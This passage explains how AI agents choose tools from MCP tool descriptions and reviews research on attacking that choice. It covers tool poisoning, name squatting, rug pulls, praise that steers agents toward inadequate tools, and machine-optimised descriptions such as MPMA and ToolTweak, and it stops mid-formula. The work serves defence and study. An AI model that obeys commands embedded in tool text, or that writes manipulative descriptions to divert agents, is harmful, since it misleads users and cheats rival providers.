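# Tool selection by natural language description as an attack surface for AI agents

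## How an agent finds and chooses a tool

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that do things the model cannot do by producing text alone, such as searching the web, querying a database or sending an email. The agent chooses a tool largely by reading its name and a natural language description, both written by the tool's provider. This makes tool descriptions an attack surface, a part of a system through which an outsider can influence what the system does. A provider can word a description so that agents prefer its tool to a competitor's, insert commands to the model in the text, pose as a company that users trust, or change the tool after someone has approved it.

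Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard proposed by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare among the standard's adopters. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

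In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent and connects it to tools, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools to a host over MCP, and it may run on the user's machine or on a provider's computers. For each tool, the server supplies a tool definition, which contains the name, the description and the parameter schema, a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. Providers publish their servers and tools in directories called registries, where other people can find them. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists Hugging Face Hub, Apify and PulseMCP as examples of registries that accept third-party submissions.

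### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent when high tide will be in Brest tomorrow. The host needs a list of the available tools. For each server, it creates a client that communicates only with that server, according to Model Context Protocol's description of the architecture. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with an array of tool definitions. The host then merges all the replies into a single list, a step that Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* illustrates with a few lines of code. A host may build and store this list long before the user asks the question.

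Next, the host places the definitions and the user's question in the model's context, the text that the model processes when it generates a reply. The model then produces a short structured output that names one tool, in this case a tide-table tool, and fills in its arguments, the port "Brest" and tomorrow's date. The tool has not run yet. The host reads the output, may ask the user to confirm, and sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs its own code and returns a result. The host adds that result to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

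The model infers which tool will help from the provider's text, the user's question and whatever it learned in training. It never inspects the tool's code, so if a tool described as returning tide tables does something else, nothing in the exchange so far reveals the difference.

The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 kept this sequence but changed much of what surrounds it. It removed the opening handshake between client and server and the option of keeping a session open between them. Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a client can send an optional `server/discover` request to learn in advance what a server supports. Anthropic began rolling out the revision across its Claude products on the day of release (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

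Two of the changes affect who sees which definitions. Replies to `tools/list` now include how long a client may reuse them, so a host can use a stored copy for, say, five minutes before asking again. A server also may no longer offer different lists on different connections, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists first among the major changes. The list may still depend on the authorization sent with the request, because a server might show some tools only to users with the right permissions. A security reviewer and an ordinary user can therefore receive different lists from a server that follows every rule, and a dishonest server can ignore the rules.

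### Who writes a tool definition and who reads it

A definition for the tide-table tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "tide_times",
  "title": "Tide Tables",
  "description": "Lists high and low tides at a European port on one date.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "port": { "type": "string", "description": "Port, e.g. Brest" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Day as YYYY-MM-DD" }
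    },
    "required": ["port", "date"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The server's provider wrote every field, although a host that combines several servers may add a prefix to the name. The fields have different audiences, and the table below follows the division in the protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

| Field | What it is for | Does the user see it? | Does the model see it? |
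|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Identifies the tool in a call | Depends on the host | Yes |
| `title` | Display name for people | Yes, where the host shows one | Not needed for the choice |
| `description` | Explains what the tool does | Depends on the host | Yes |
| `inputSchema` | Lists and explains the inputs | Depends on the host; the host should show the filled-in values before a call | Yes |
| `annotations` | Hints about behaviour, such as "only reads data" | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |

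The specification calls the description "human-readable", but its main reader is the model. The specification recommends that hosts make clear which tools they expose to the model and that a person always be able to refuse a call, but a host can do both without displaying the full description. A user may approve "Tide Tables" based on its title and icon while the model works from several paragraphs that the user has never opened. Tool poisoning exploits this gap by placing commands to the model inside a tool definition.

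Annotations state in a fixed format whether a tool only reads data or can also destroy it, but the provider writes these too, and under the specification a client must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server. Many providers also leave them out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) covers 195 working servers drawn at random from the protocol's official registry, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. Of the servers, 72 had annotations on every tool, 122 had none, and one offered no tools. No tool in the sample had a schema that broke the formal rules seriously enough to be unusable. Software can check a schema automatically, but no comparable check exists for whether a description is true.

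An agent can't rely much on tool names either. A tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers can each offer a tool named `search`, so the specification recommends prefixes. It also warns hosts against using a server's self-declared name to tell such tools apart, because two servers can share that name too.

### When there are too many tools to show

Placing every definition in the context works for a handful of tools, but the definitions soon use many tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the documentation for a feature that addresses this problem, describes a typical set of five servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) that takes up about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work. According to the same documentation, Claude's ability to pick the right tool also declines beyond 30 to 50 tools. Users can reach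 that range with only a few servers. The median server in the random draw offered 8 tools, so six servers of that size offer 48, and the largest server in the sample offered 300 alone.

The usual answer is to split the choice into two steps, retrieval and selection. A retriever, which is a search program, scores every tool's text against the request and keeps the best few. The model then reads only those and picks one. Shi and colleagues give a formal account of a common version. Let $q$ be the user's request and $D = \{d_1, \dots, d_n\}$ the texts describing the $n$ available tools. One encoder, $f_q$, turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and another encoder, $f_d$, does the same for each tool text. Texts with similar meanings should receive similar embeddings. A function $Sim$, often the cosine of the angle between the two lists treated as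 vectors, measures how close they are. The retriever keeps the $k$ closest tools:

$$D_k = \text{Top-}k(q; D) = \text{Top-}k_{\,d_j \in D}\; Sim\big(f_q(q),\, f_d(d_j)\big)$$

The model $E$ then makes its choice $d^*$ from the short list alone:

$$E(q, D_k) = d^*, \qquad d^* \in D_k$$

In Shi and colleagues' setup, the model receives the request, the names and descriptions of the $k$ tools, and an instruction to choose exactly one tool and output only its name.

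A small example shows how the first step affects the second. The request is "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?", there are four tools, and $k = 2$. The embeddings here are invented and have two numbers each, whereas real ones have hundreds or more. Each is scaled to length 1, so the cosine of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

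| Tool | Description | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forecast_daily` | Day-by-day weather forecast for a city | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| `climate_averages` | Typical monthly rainfall for a city | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 + 0.00 = 0.80 |
| `metservice_query` | Queries the v2 endpoint | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.00 + 0.60 = 0.60 |
| `convert_currency` | Converts an amount between currencies | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.00 |

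The retriever keeps `forecast_daily` and `climate_averages`. Suppose `metservice_query` connects to the national weather service and would give the most accurate answer of the four tools. The model cannot choose it, and neither could a more capable model, because the tool's description never enters the context.

Suppose the provider of `metservice_query` rewrites the description as "Official rain and temperature forecast for any city", and the new text has the embedding (0.96, 0.28). Its similarity rises to 0.768 + 0.168, or about 0.94. The tool takes second place and `climate_averages` drops out, although no code has changed. Here the new description is honest and the user is better off, but the retriever would have given the same score to the same words from a provider that had no weather data.

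In this kind of system, an attacker needs a single description that matches requests closely enough for the retriever to return the tool and also persuades the model to choose it. A tool's selection rate, the share of requests for which the agent picks it, is the share for which the retriever returns it multiplied by the share of those for which the model then chooses it. If the retriever returns a tool for 90% of relevant requests and the model chooses it in half of those cases, its selection rate is 45%.

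### How current products search for tools

Not all commercial products use the embedding retrieval that the formula describes. Anthropic's built-in tool search comes in two variants. In one, Claude writes a regular expression, a pattern such as "any text containing *weather*", and the search returns the tools that match it. In the other, Claude writes a query in ordinary language and the search ranks tools by BM25, a formula that scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Both variants search tool names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions. The catalogue can hold up to 10,000 tools, and by default a search returns up to five, whose full definitions then enter the context. Developers who want embeddings can supply their own search program.

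When a search tool matches literal words, the provider's choice of words strongly affects which tools it finds. Anthropic advises developers to add common keywords to their descriptions and to use words that match how users describe their tasks. This is sound advice, but a dishonest developer can follow it as easily as an honest one. A provider can also place search terms in the argument descriptions, which a casual reviewer may skip.

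In OpenAI's version, the model chooses earlier in the process. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes how developers can group tools into namespaces (named bundles of functions) or attach whole MCP servers. At the start, the model receives only the name and description of each namespace or server. When the model selects one, the search loads the functions inside. The documentation does not specify a ranking method for the hosted search, and developers can run the lookup in their own application instead. For a function outside any namespace, the model receives the name and description from the start, and the search mainly defers loading the parameter schema. When tools are grouped by server, one or two sentences about the whole server can determine whether the model ever receives the descriptions of its tools.

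Under either design, a tool that misses one short list may appear in the next. Claude can search again with a different pattern or ask for more than five results, and OpenAI's models can load several namespaces in one search. Still, a model that has found a plausible tool has little reason to keep looking. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the tools that a search has loaded stay available in later turns until the software condenses the older part of the conversation, according to the kit's documentation.

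Model Context Protocol's *client best practices* recommends that hosts that build their own search hold back tool definitions once they fill between 1% and 5% of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. It allows keyword search, embeddings, both, or a second, cheaper model that reads the catalogue and proposes candidates. Each method depends on different features of a description, so an attacker who does not know which one a host uses has to write text that does well under several.

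Skills also load a little text first and the rest on demand. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Its main file, by convention named `SKILL.md`, begins with the skill's name and a short description. The agent keeps these few lines in context and opens the full instructions only when they seem relevant to the task. Under the MCP guidance, a skill file may declare which servers it needs, and the host connects them when the agent invokes the skill. A short description can therefore determine which servers an agent connects to, as well as which instructions it follows.

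### How good real descriptions are

All of this depends on text that providers often write badly. Hasan and colleagues collected the definitions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers and looked for "smells", the software engineering term for recurring weaknesses that are not outright errors but tend to cause trouble later. They derived six criteria for a good description from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, including tutorials, blog posts and research articles. A description should make the tool's purpose clear, give guidelines for when and how to use it, state its limitations, explain its parameters, include examples, and be long enough for the tool's complexity.

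Three language models from different developers then graded every description on each of the six points, from 1 to 5. An average score below 3 on any point counted as a smell. At least one smell appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions: 89.8% did not state the tool's limitations, 89.3% had missing or inadequate usage guidelines, 84.3% explained the parameters poorly, and 56% left the tool's purpose unclear.

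The headline figure is high partly because the standard is demanding. A description that explains its tool well but lacks an adequate example fails, yet when Hasan and colleagues later removed examples from improved descriptions, agents performed about as well. Some descriptions also failed narrowly. The search tool for the rental site Airbnb received grades of 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, an average of about 2.7, and was therefore counted among the 56% with an unclear purpose. The three models agreed well on five of the six points and moderately on examples, which suggests that they applied the standard consistently, but not that the threshold is in the right place. The 56% figure is more informative than the headline figure because a retriever or a model relies most on purpose to distinguish one tool from another.

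Vague tool descriptions cause problems even when nobody means harm. Hasan and colleagues describe a tool for historical share prices whose description mentioned using either a "period" or "start and end", but didn't name the start and end parameters or give a date format. When asked about a single month, an agent would fall back on the period setting and download years of data. Adding explicit date parameters to the description fixed the problem. On a larger benchmark, the researchers added the missing information to tool descriptions, and the share of tasks that agents completed rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. However, the agents also took 67.46% more steps, and performance fell in 16.67% of the cases tested. The experiments used models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, and newer models may handle poor descriptions better.

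The servers in this study came from earlier benchmarks, so they are not a random sample of servers in use. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a separate survey of 10,831 servers, also found widespread deficiencies. Its experiments showed that, among equivalent tools, agents more often select those with better-written descriptions.

Hasan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in description quality between the 23 servers maintained by companies such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft and the 80 from the wider community. The quality of a description therefore doesn't help distinguish a genuine provider from an impostor. Because so many honest descriptions fall short, an attacker may gain an advantage just by writing a clear and complete one.

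### Four moments of trust

Between a provider's first upload and an agent's call, other parties take the provider's word at four separate moments: listing, installation, selection and update.

A registry lists a tool by publishing the provider's entry. People who browse the registry tend to assume that an entry with a company's name comes from that company. In name squatting, an attacker exploits this assumption by registering a name that people or agents will mistake for that of someone else's tool.

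Next, a user or an administrator installs the server by connecting it to a host. Its tool definitions can then enter the model's context alongside those of every other connected server. If the host loads all definitions at the start, a poisoned definition reaches the model even if the agent never calls the tool.

During selection, the retriever and the model rely on a tool's description to determine whether it fits the request. Persuasive wording and text that attackers have optimised by machine take effect at this stage. So does shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool.

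An update is the easiest moment to overlook because it may happen without any decision by the user. The protocol allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and a server that supports change notices should send them to subscribed clients. However, the code behind a tool can change while its definition stays the same, which leaves the server with no list change to announce. A harmful change of either kind, made after someone reviewed or approved the tool, is called a rug pull.

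## How wording sways the choice between similar tools

When several tools can do the same job, an agent has little information besides their wording to choose between them. A provider can therefore get its tool used more often with text that contains no hidden command and looks like ordinary advertising. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a few added words can increase a tool's use. The paper first appeared in May 2025 as *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, with tests on 10 models. The final version, from November 2025, covers 17.

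### A contest between two identical tools

The researchers took 258 items from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which each item pairs a user's question with one tool that can answer it. They added a second tool to each item, with the same interface but an edited description. They ran every item twice, once with the edited tool listed first and once with it listed second, to cancel out any advantage from position. For each tool, they measured the share of runs in which the model called it with correct arguments and made no faulty call to it. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because a model could call both tools in one run.

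The single edit with the largest effect was adding an assertion that the function was the most effective one for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. With this edit, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool about seven times as often as the original. Claiming that developers actively maintain the tool also raised its use strongly. Mentioning a well-known company such as OpenAI or Google increased use by GPT-4.1 but had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers also tried usage examples, numerical claims, changes of length and tone, and descriptions in several languages. When they combined several edits, both models used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original.

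They then tested the most effective edits against one another on all 17 models. The assertive sentence and the combined edit again did best, and the maintenance claim worked especially well on proprietary models. According to Faghih and colleagues' conference poster, larger models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were also vulnerable.

These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the effect carried over to at least two later models. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, reused two of the edits as a check on GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models. The assertive sentence raised the edited tool's share of choices by 49 percentage points for nano and 38 for mini. When the descriptions are identical, a tool is chosen in about half the trials, so a gain of 49 points means nano picked the edited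 tool nearly every time.

However, the assertive sentence combines a boast with an instruction to the model. An experiment has to separate the two to measure the effect of advertising alone.

### Praise that carries no information

Wang built tool descriptions from interchangeable blocks. Both descriptions in a trial gave the same account of what the tool does. One might also include either a verifiable specification or a sentence of praise, which Wang defines as sales language that makes no checkable claim. Wang added neutral filler to even out the length, and used a script to confirm that no praise phrase contained numbers, units or words about capabilities.

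The agent received one request and two tool descriptions and had to call exactly one tool. Wang repeated every trial with the descriptions in reverse order. The study was preregistered, meaning that Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, but the plan was stored in the project's own code repository rather than with an independent registry. The main tests covered 11 domains, such as weather, email and web search. Wang held back three more domains until the analysis was final, then ran them once. GPT-5.4-nano was tested on all 11 main domains, but the budget limited GPT-5.4-mini to three in this part of the work.

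| Text added to one of two equivalent tools | Example | Change for nano (points) | Change for mini (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Social proof | Popular among developers | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | Vouched for by well-known software architects | +7 | +24 |
| Outcome framing | Promises delighted users | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds stacked | | +44 | +43 |
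| Verifiable specification | 9 km forecast grid, updated every 6 hours | +28 | +40 |

Stacked praise raised the tool's share of choices from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. For nano, the small gains from authority and outcome framing were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The specification did no better than one superlative. For nano it did 3.2 points worse, with a 95% interval from 9.1 points worse to 2.7 better, and for mini the two were practically equal. This is partly understandable, because the rival's description gave no grid resolution to compare with the 9 km, and the agent could not check the figure. But a provider that states a false specification can later be caught by a user, a risk it doesn't take by calling itself "world-class". A careful buyer would give the provider some credit for taking that risk, which these models did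 not do.

In an earlier exploratory experiment with four models, Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to sales copy that already contained superlatives. The share of trials in which the models picked the tool fell by 2 percentage points. Three of the four models already picked the version with only superlatives almost every time, so the test had little room to show a gain.

On the sealed domains, stacked praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a significant effect there, but the test was smaller and could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points. Wang also calls the preregistered results provisional because ratings from two people were not yet available. They were supposed to judge, without knowing the results, whether any praise phrase made a checkable claim. The outcome for each hypothesis was the same when Wang kept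 every phrase in the analysis, including the trials that the plan had excluded.

The exploratory experiments covered more models with looser controls. All five models favoured the sales copy over a neutral description of the same tool. DeepSeek-V3 picked it in about 95% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 68%, where 50% would mean no preference. No single kind of praise measurably changed Claude's choices. The direction of these preferences is more informative than their size, because the sales copy was longer and included words about capabilities, and Wang had chosen domains where earlier runs had shown large effects.

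### Six servers that do the same job

Real agents may face more than two candidates, and competing providers may charge for each call. In *MPMA* (short for "MCP Preference Manipulation Attack"), Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), a team led by a different Wang, built such a market inside Cline, a widely used MCP host. For each of eight common kinds of server, such as weather, web search and cryptocurrency prices, they placed one manipulated server next to five rivals with the same function and paraphrased descriptions. They then gave each of five models ten requests, and counted the attack as successful when the model chose the manipulated server.

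The crudest version began the tool's description with a sentence calling the tool the best in the world. The model then chose that tool for every request in almost every combination of model and server. Adding the word "best" to the tool's name also worked in most cases, although GPT-4o sometimes chose the renamed tool less often than the one time in six that an even split among six servers would produce.

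The team also had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions in four advertising styles: authoritative, emotional, exaggerated and subliminal (indirect suggestion). An automated search then made the wording less conspicuous. Averaged over the four styles, the attack success rate was 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79% for DeepSeek-V3, 74% for Qwen3, 63% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22% for GPT-4o. The authoritative style, which imitates expert advice or a user's recommendation, reached at least 95% on every model except GPT-4o. But in *Advertising to Agents*, authority was one of the less effective kinds of praise for GPT-5.4-nano. The two results are hard to compare because GPT-4o rewrote the whole description, while the later experiment added one controlled phrase.

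The one-in-six baseline also needs some caution, because Wang and colleagues calculated it by assuming that unmanipulated servers share requests evenly, rather than measuring it. Many of their results are 0% or 100%. With GPT-4o, for example, the exaggerated style won all ten web-search requests and none of the requests for six of the other seven servers. When choices are this lopsided, some of the wins may reflect the model's existing preference for one paraphrase over another.

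### When praise wins over fitness for the task

If two tools are equally good, a user loses nothing when the agent picks the one with more praise, but the user does lose when the praised tool cannot do the job. In further trials, Wang added the praise to the description of the weaker of two tools and plainly stated the tool's limit there.

The effect of praise depended on the kind of limit the tool had. Neither model ever picked a tool with the wrong coverage or language, however much praise its description carried. For a weather forecast in Nairobi, for example, neither chose a tool that covered only the United States over one that covered the world. When the limit was a number too small for the task, stacked praise raised nano's choice of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. Mini's share rose from 0% to 21%, though it ran only two domains of this kind.

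A wrong region contradicts the request directly, since the agent can see that Nairobi is not in the United States without comparing quantities. With a numerical limit, the agent has to find the figure, relate it to the request, sometimes convert units, and conclude that the limit is too low. When no praise was present, Nano picked the right tool in 84% of these trials, so it could usually make this comparison. Praise seems to sway the choice when the comparison leaves the model less certain. The results for individual applications partly fit this explanation.

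| Task | Limit of the praised tool | Limit of its rival | Nano picks the praised tool: without praise | With stacked praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 web sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| Invite 40 people to a meeting | 5 attendees | 100 attendees | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 subscribers | 3 recipients | 500 recipients | 0% | 20% |
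| Analyse 250,000 rows | 1,000 rows | 10 million rows | 3% | 13% |

The worst failures came where the units differed or the shortfall was small. Web search was the only application in which mini also failed, picking the wrong tool 43% of the time in the praise condition. The meeting example fits this pattern less well, because nano chose wrongly in 35% of trials even though five attendees is obviously fewer than 40. Six applications are too few to establish the cause.

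Wang also separated numerical limits from coverage limits only after seeing the data. The preregistered test pooled the two, and the praised tool's share rose by 13 points for nano and 14 for mini. On the main domains, the result met the preregistered criterion for mini but not for nano, because the criterion also required at least two kinds of praise to have significant effects individually.

The clean result for coverage does not extend to every model either. In the exploratory experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a promoted tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini never did, but in 75% to 100% of trials they picked a promoted search tool that returned 5 results over one that returned 10. That task called only for broad coverage, so the 5-result tool was a poorer choice but not a failure.

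When a tool demanded unnecessary personal data, praise raised the share choosing it by at most 3 percentage points. However, the requests in this test stated that the task needed no personal data, which made the right choice easier than it would be for most real requests.

### The order of the list

A tool's position in the list can affect the choice as much as praise in its description. When Wang gave nano and mini two tools with identical descriptions, they chose the first in about 86% of trials. In the exploratory experiments with two neutral descriptions, DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models also favoured the first tool, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second in 79% of trials.

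The direction can change even within a single model. When praise appeared next to a numerical limit that was too small, nano chose the capable tool 71 points more often if it came second. When a coverage limit was the deciding factor, order had no effect.

For nano, praise outweighed a bad position. It picked a tool with stacked praise in second place 98% of the time, compared with 76% for a plain tool in first place. For mini, the two rates were about equal. In an exploratory test with five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the one with sales copy every time, whatever its position. Claude picked it in 47% of trials, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

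A provider usually cannot set the order of the tools directly, because the host assembles the list. But if the host sorts tools by name or by how closely they match the request, the provider's text also affects their position. If an experiment does not vary the order, an advantage from position can look like an effect of wording, so both two-tool studies ran every trial in both orders.

### Preferences that nobody planted

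Models also favour some tools when no provider is trying to manipulate them. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied ten groups of five real online services that did the same job, such as translation or weather forecasting. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that all five services could handle, and they ran each request five times so that each service was listed first once.

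To measure bias, they compared the models' choices with an even split. If $P_i$ is the share of requests that go to tool $i$ and there are $K$ equivalent tools, the bias is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Suppose one of five tools gets 60% of the requests and the others get 10% each. An even split would give each tool 20%, so the differences add up to 40 + 4 × 10 = 80 percentage points. Half of that, 40%, is the share of requests that would have to move to another tool to make the split even. With five tools, the largest possible value is 80%, when one tool gets every request.

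Across seven models, bias towards particular tools ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bias towards particular list positions, measured the same way, ranged from 17% for the largest Qwen3 model to 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models tended to rely more on position when no tool stood out. Most of the models were also biased towards the same tools, so if one model rarely picks a provider, several others may rarely pick it too.

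The strongest predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. Promotional wording had little consistent influence, which seems to conflict with the large effects of praise in the other experiments. The difference in method probably explains this. Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 existing tools whose descriptions differed in many ways at once, and with so few tools they could easily have missed a moderate effect of praise. The experiments on praise held everything else constant. Promotional wording may have a large effect when several descriptions fit the request equally well, but little effect when one clearly fits best. Together, all the features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured explained less than 40% of the variation between tools.

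The researchers altered the tools' text to test what drove the models' choices. When they swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved about a third of its choices to different tools. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. Even when the researchers scrambled names, descriptions and parameter explanations into random text, the models did not choose evenly.

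Some of the remaining preference may come from training. The team further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 3.5 million tokens filled with information about one language-detection service. That service's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A provider whose documentation appears widely on the web might gain a similar advantage without trying, although information about the service was much more concentrated in the experiment than it would be in normal training data.

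### Labels, warnings and structured fields

Wang tested several remedies. In the exploratory experiments, a "Sponsored" label on the promoted tool lowered its share of choices by 26 to 34 points for four of five models but had little effect on DeepSeek-V3. Even with the label, every model except Claude chose the promoted tool in more than half the trials. A mediocre three-star rating that marked the tool as a commercial partner had a more variable effect, lowering its share by 13 to 42 points. Wang notes that several of these reductions become uncertain once the analysis allows for differences between domains.

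A label of this kind also requires someone who knows what to label. Search engines can mark advertisements because advertisers pay them for placement. A provider that praises its own tool in the tool's description makes no such payment, and it won't add the label itself.

Warning the agent had less effect. Wang added a note to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) saying that some of the tools came from commercial partners. The promoted tool's share fell by 12 points for Claude and did not change measurably for the other four models. A more specific warning might work better, since this one did not tell the agent to disregard praise or compare the tools' limits.

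The preregistered part tested descriptions that gave the tool's function and its limit in separate, labelled fields instead of running all the text together. The table shows how often each model chose the capable tool when the limit was numerical and only the weaker tool's description included praise.

| What the agent read | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous prose, with praise | 49% | 89% |
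| Separate fields, with praise in a field of its own | 75% | 87% |
| Separate fields, without praise | 88% | 100% |

Switching from prose to fields raised nano's score by 26 points, and removing praise raised it by another 13. Only removing praise helped mini. Nano had already scored 84% with comparable prose that contained no praise, so fields were only slightly better than prose once the praise was gone. Fields mainly helped by weakening the effect of praise on nano. They also reduced the influence of list order on nano from 71 points to 20.

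Removing praise is harder in real descriptions than in the experiment, where Wang had written the praise as separate sentences and knew exactly what to cut. In a real description, a word like "fast" can be a boast or a useful fact, and someone has to decide which. A numeric field avoids that judgement, but a provider can still enter a false number, and Wang did not test any way to verify the fields. Only a registry or a host can require all providers to use such fields.

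Blankenstein and colleagues took the final choice away from the main model. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, first selects the tools that can handle the request, and the software then picks one of them at random. More than 99% of the tools the smaller model selected were suitable, and it found 89% of all the suitable ones. The resulting choices were much more even, and praise in a tool's description doesn't improve its chances once the tool has passed the filter.

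Random choice has drawbacks too. Among tools that can do the job, it gives a slow or unreliable one the same share of requests as an excellent one. It also lets a provider gain a larger share by publishing several copies of the same tool. And if a harmful tool is one of five that pass the filter, it still receives a fifth of the requests.

Faghih and colleagues suggest basing the choice on records of past use, either the user's own or a community's. This would give agents evidence that providers do not write. But if agents have been choosing tools for their wording, a count of past calls would repeat the bias, so the records would need to include whether the tools worked.

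### Where marketing ends and attack begins

Security researchers disagree about which wording counts as an attack. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists preference manipulation as an attack and includes phrases such as "recommended", "most secure" and "fastest" among its examples. It also lists descriptions packed with hundreds of search terms. A definition this wide would cover a lot of ordinary product copy. Faghih and colleagues take a milder view of the same kind of edits. They describe them as a powerful way for developers to promote their tools, but also as a sign that agents need a more reliable basis for choosing.

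Providers have a reasonable case for promoting their tools in descriptions. They know their tools better than anyone else, and the agent has no other account of what a tool can do. "Actively maintained" may be true, and it is useful because an abandoned tool is more likely to fail. Even "fastest" may be accurate, based on a fair comparison. Platforms also encourage providers to write with selection in mind, as Anthropic does in its advice on keywords. An honest provider that keeps to dry facts will lose requests to a rival that uses promotional wording.

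Wang illustrates this last point with a simple model in which each tool receives requests in proportion to the appeal of its description. Stacked praise made the odds of nano selecting a tool about 23 times as high. If two providers both praise their tools, each gets half the requests. If one stops, its share falls to 1 in 24, or about 4%. It loses 46 of its 50 percentage points, so praise is profitable as long as it costs less than 92% of what an even share is worth. The rival faces the same calculation, so both pay for praise that benefits neither, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

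One small experiment suggests that manipulated tools may not always beat plain ones. In Wang and colleagues' study, six of eight competing time servers had manipulated names or descriptions, and the other two had plain ones. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a plain server every time, and their replies gave its straightforwardness as the reason. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulated ones. The test covered only time servers.

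Providers have a financial motive to sway the choice even when their tools work as described. The attacker in that study is a provider of a paid server that wants more calls than its competitors. The team estimates that the "best in the world" sentence could divert about $248,000 a year among five web-search servers, assuming that 1% of users pay and that each paying user makes ten calls a day. The attack is closer to unfair competition than to a break-in, since its victims are mainly rival providers, along with users who pay for a service they would not have chosen.

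US law generally tolerates vague boasts in advertising aimed at people, on the grounds that reasonable buyers discount them. That justification is weaker for agents, because boasts swayed the models Wang tested about as much as specifications did. US Federal Trade Commission staff also advise search engines to keep paid results separate from natural ones. Wang leaves open whether such rules apply to text that only an agent reads.

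A workable boundary would depend more on what the text does than on how enthusiastic it sounds. A false claim about capacity, maintenance or endorsement deceives people and models alike. Telling the model to call the tool whenever possible is an instruction, even in the middle of advertising copy, so the assertive edit from 2025 crosses the boundary. Vague praise doesn't deceive anyone about a specific fact, and it is most harmful when it leads an agent to choose a tool that cannot do the job. A registry can reduce that harm without accusing the provider of anything, by keeping the praise out of the text the agent reads.

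Judging descriptions by their tone would work badly. Wang and colleagues asked five language models whether the descriptions of the eight servers looked suspicious, which gave 40 judgements for each style. The models flagged descriptions with the "best in the world" sentence in 37.5% of judgements, the untouched originals in 10%, and the refined advertising styles in 0% to 5%. The last two figures differ by only a few judgements, but a reviewer who relied on these models would have stopped the honest descriptions more often than the refined advertising ones.

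## Descriptions optimised by machine to be found and chosen

A provider can use a program to search for wording that makes an agent more likely to pick its tool, instead of writing promotional text by hand and guessing what will work. The program generates many versions of a description, tests each one on an agent, and builds on those that the agent picks most often. Researchers published several such attacks in 2025 and 2026. The attacks differ mainly in how much the attacker needs to know about the agent, from a platform's usage statistics to almost nothing. Their success rates are hard to compare because some studies count only the tool an agent picks for a single request, while others count any call during a longer task.

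### Learning from usage statistics

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, gave the attacker the most information. Their attacker is an ordinary provider on a tool marketplace who can see every competing tool, a sample of users' requests, and how often agents call each tool. The provider can change its tool's name and description but not its parameter schema. The aim is to find the name and description, together written as $t$, that maximise

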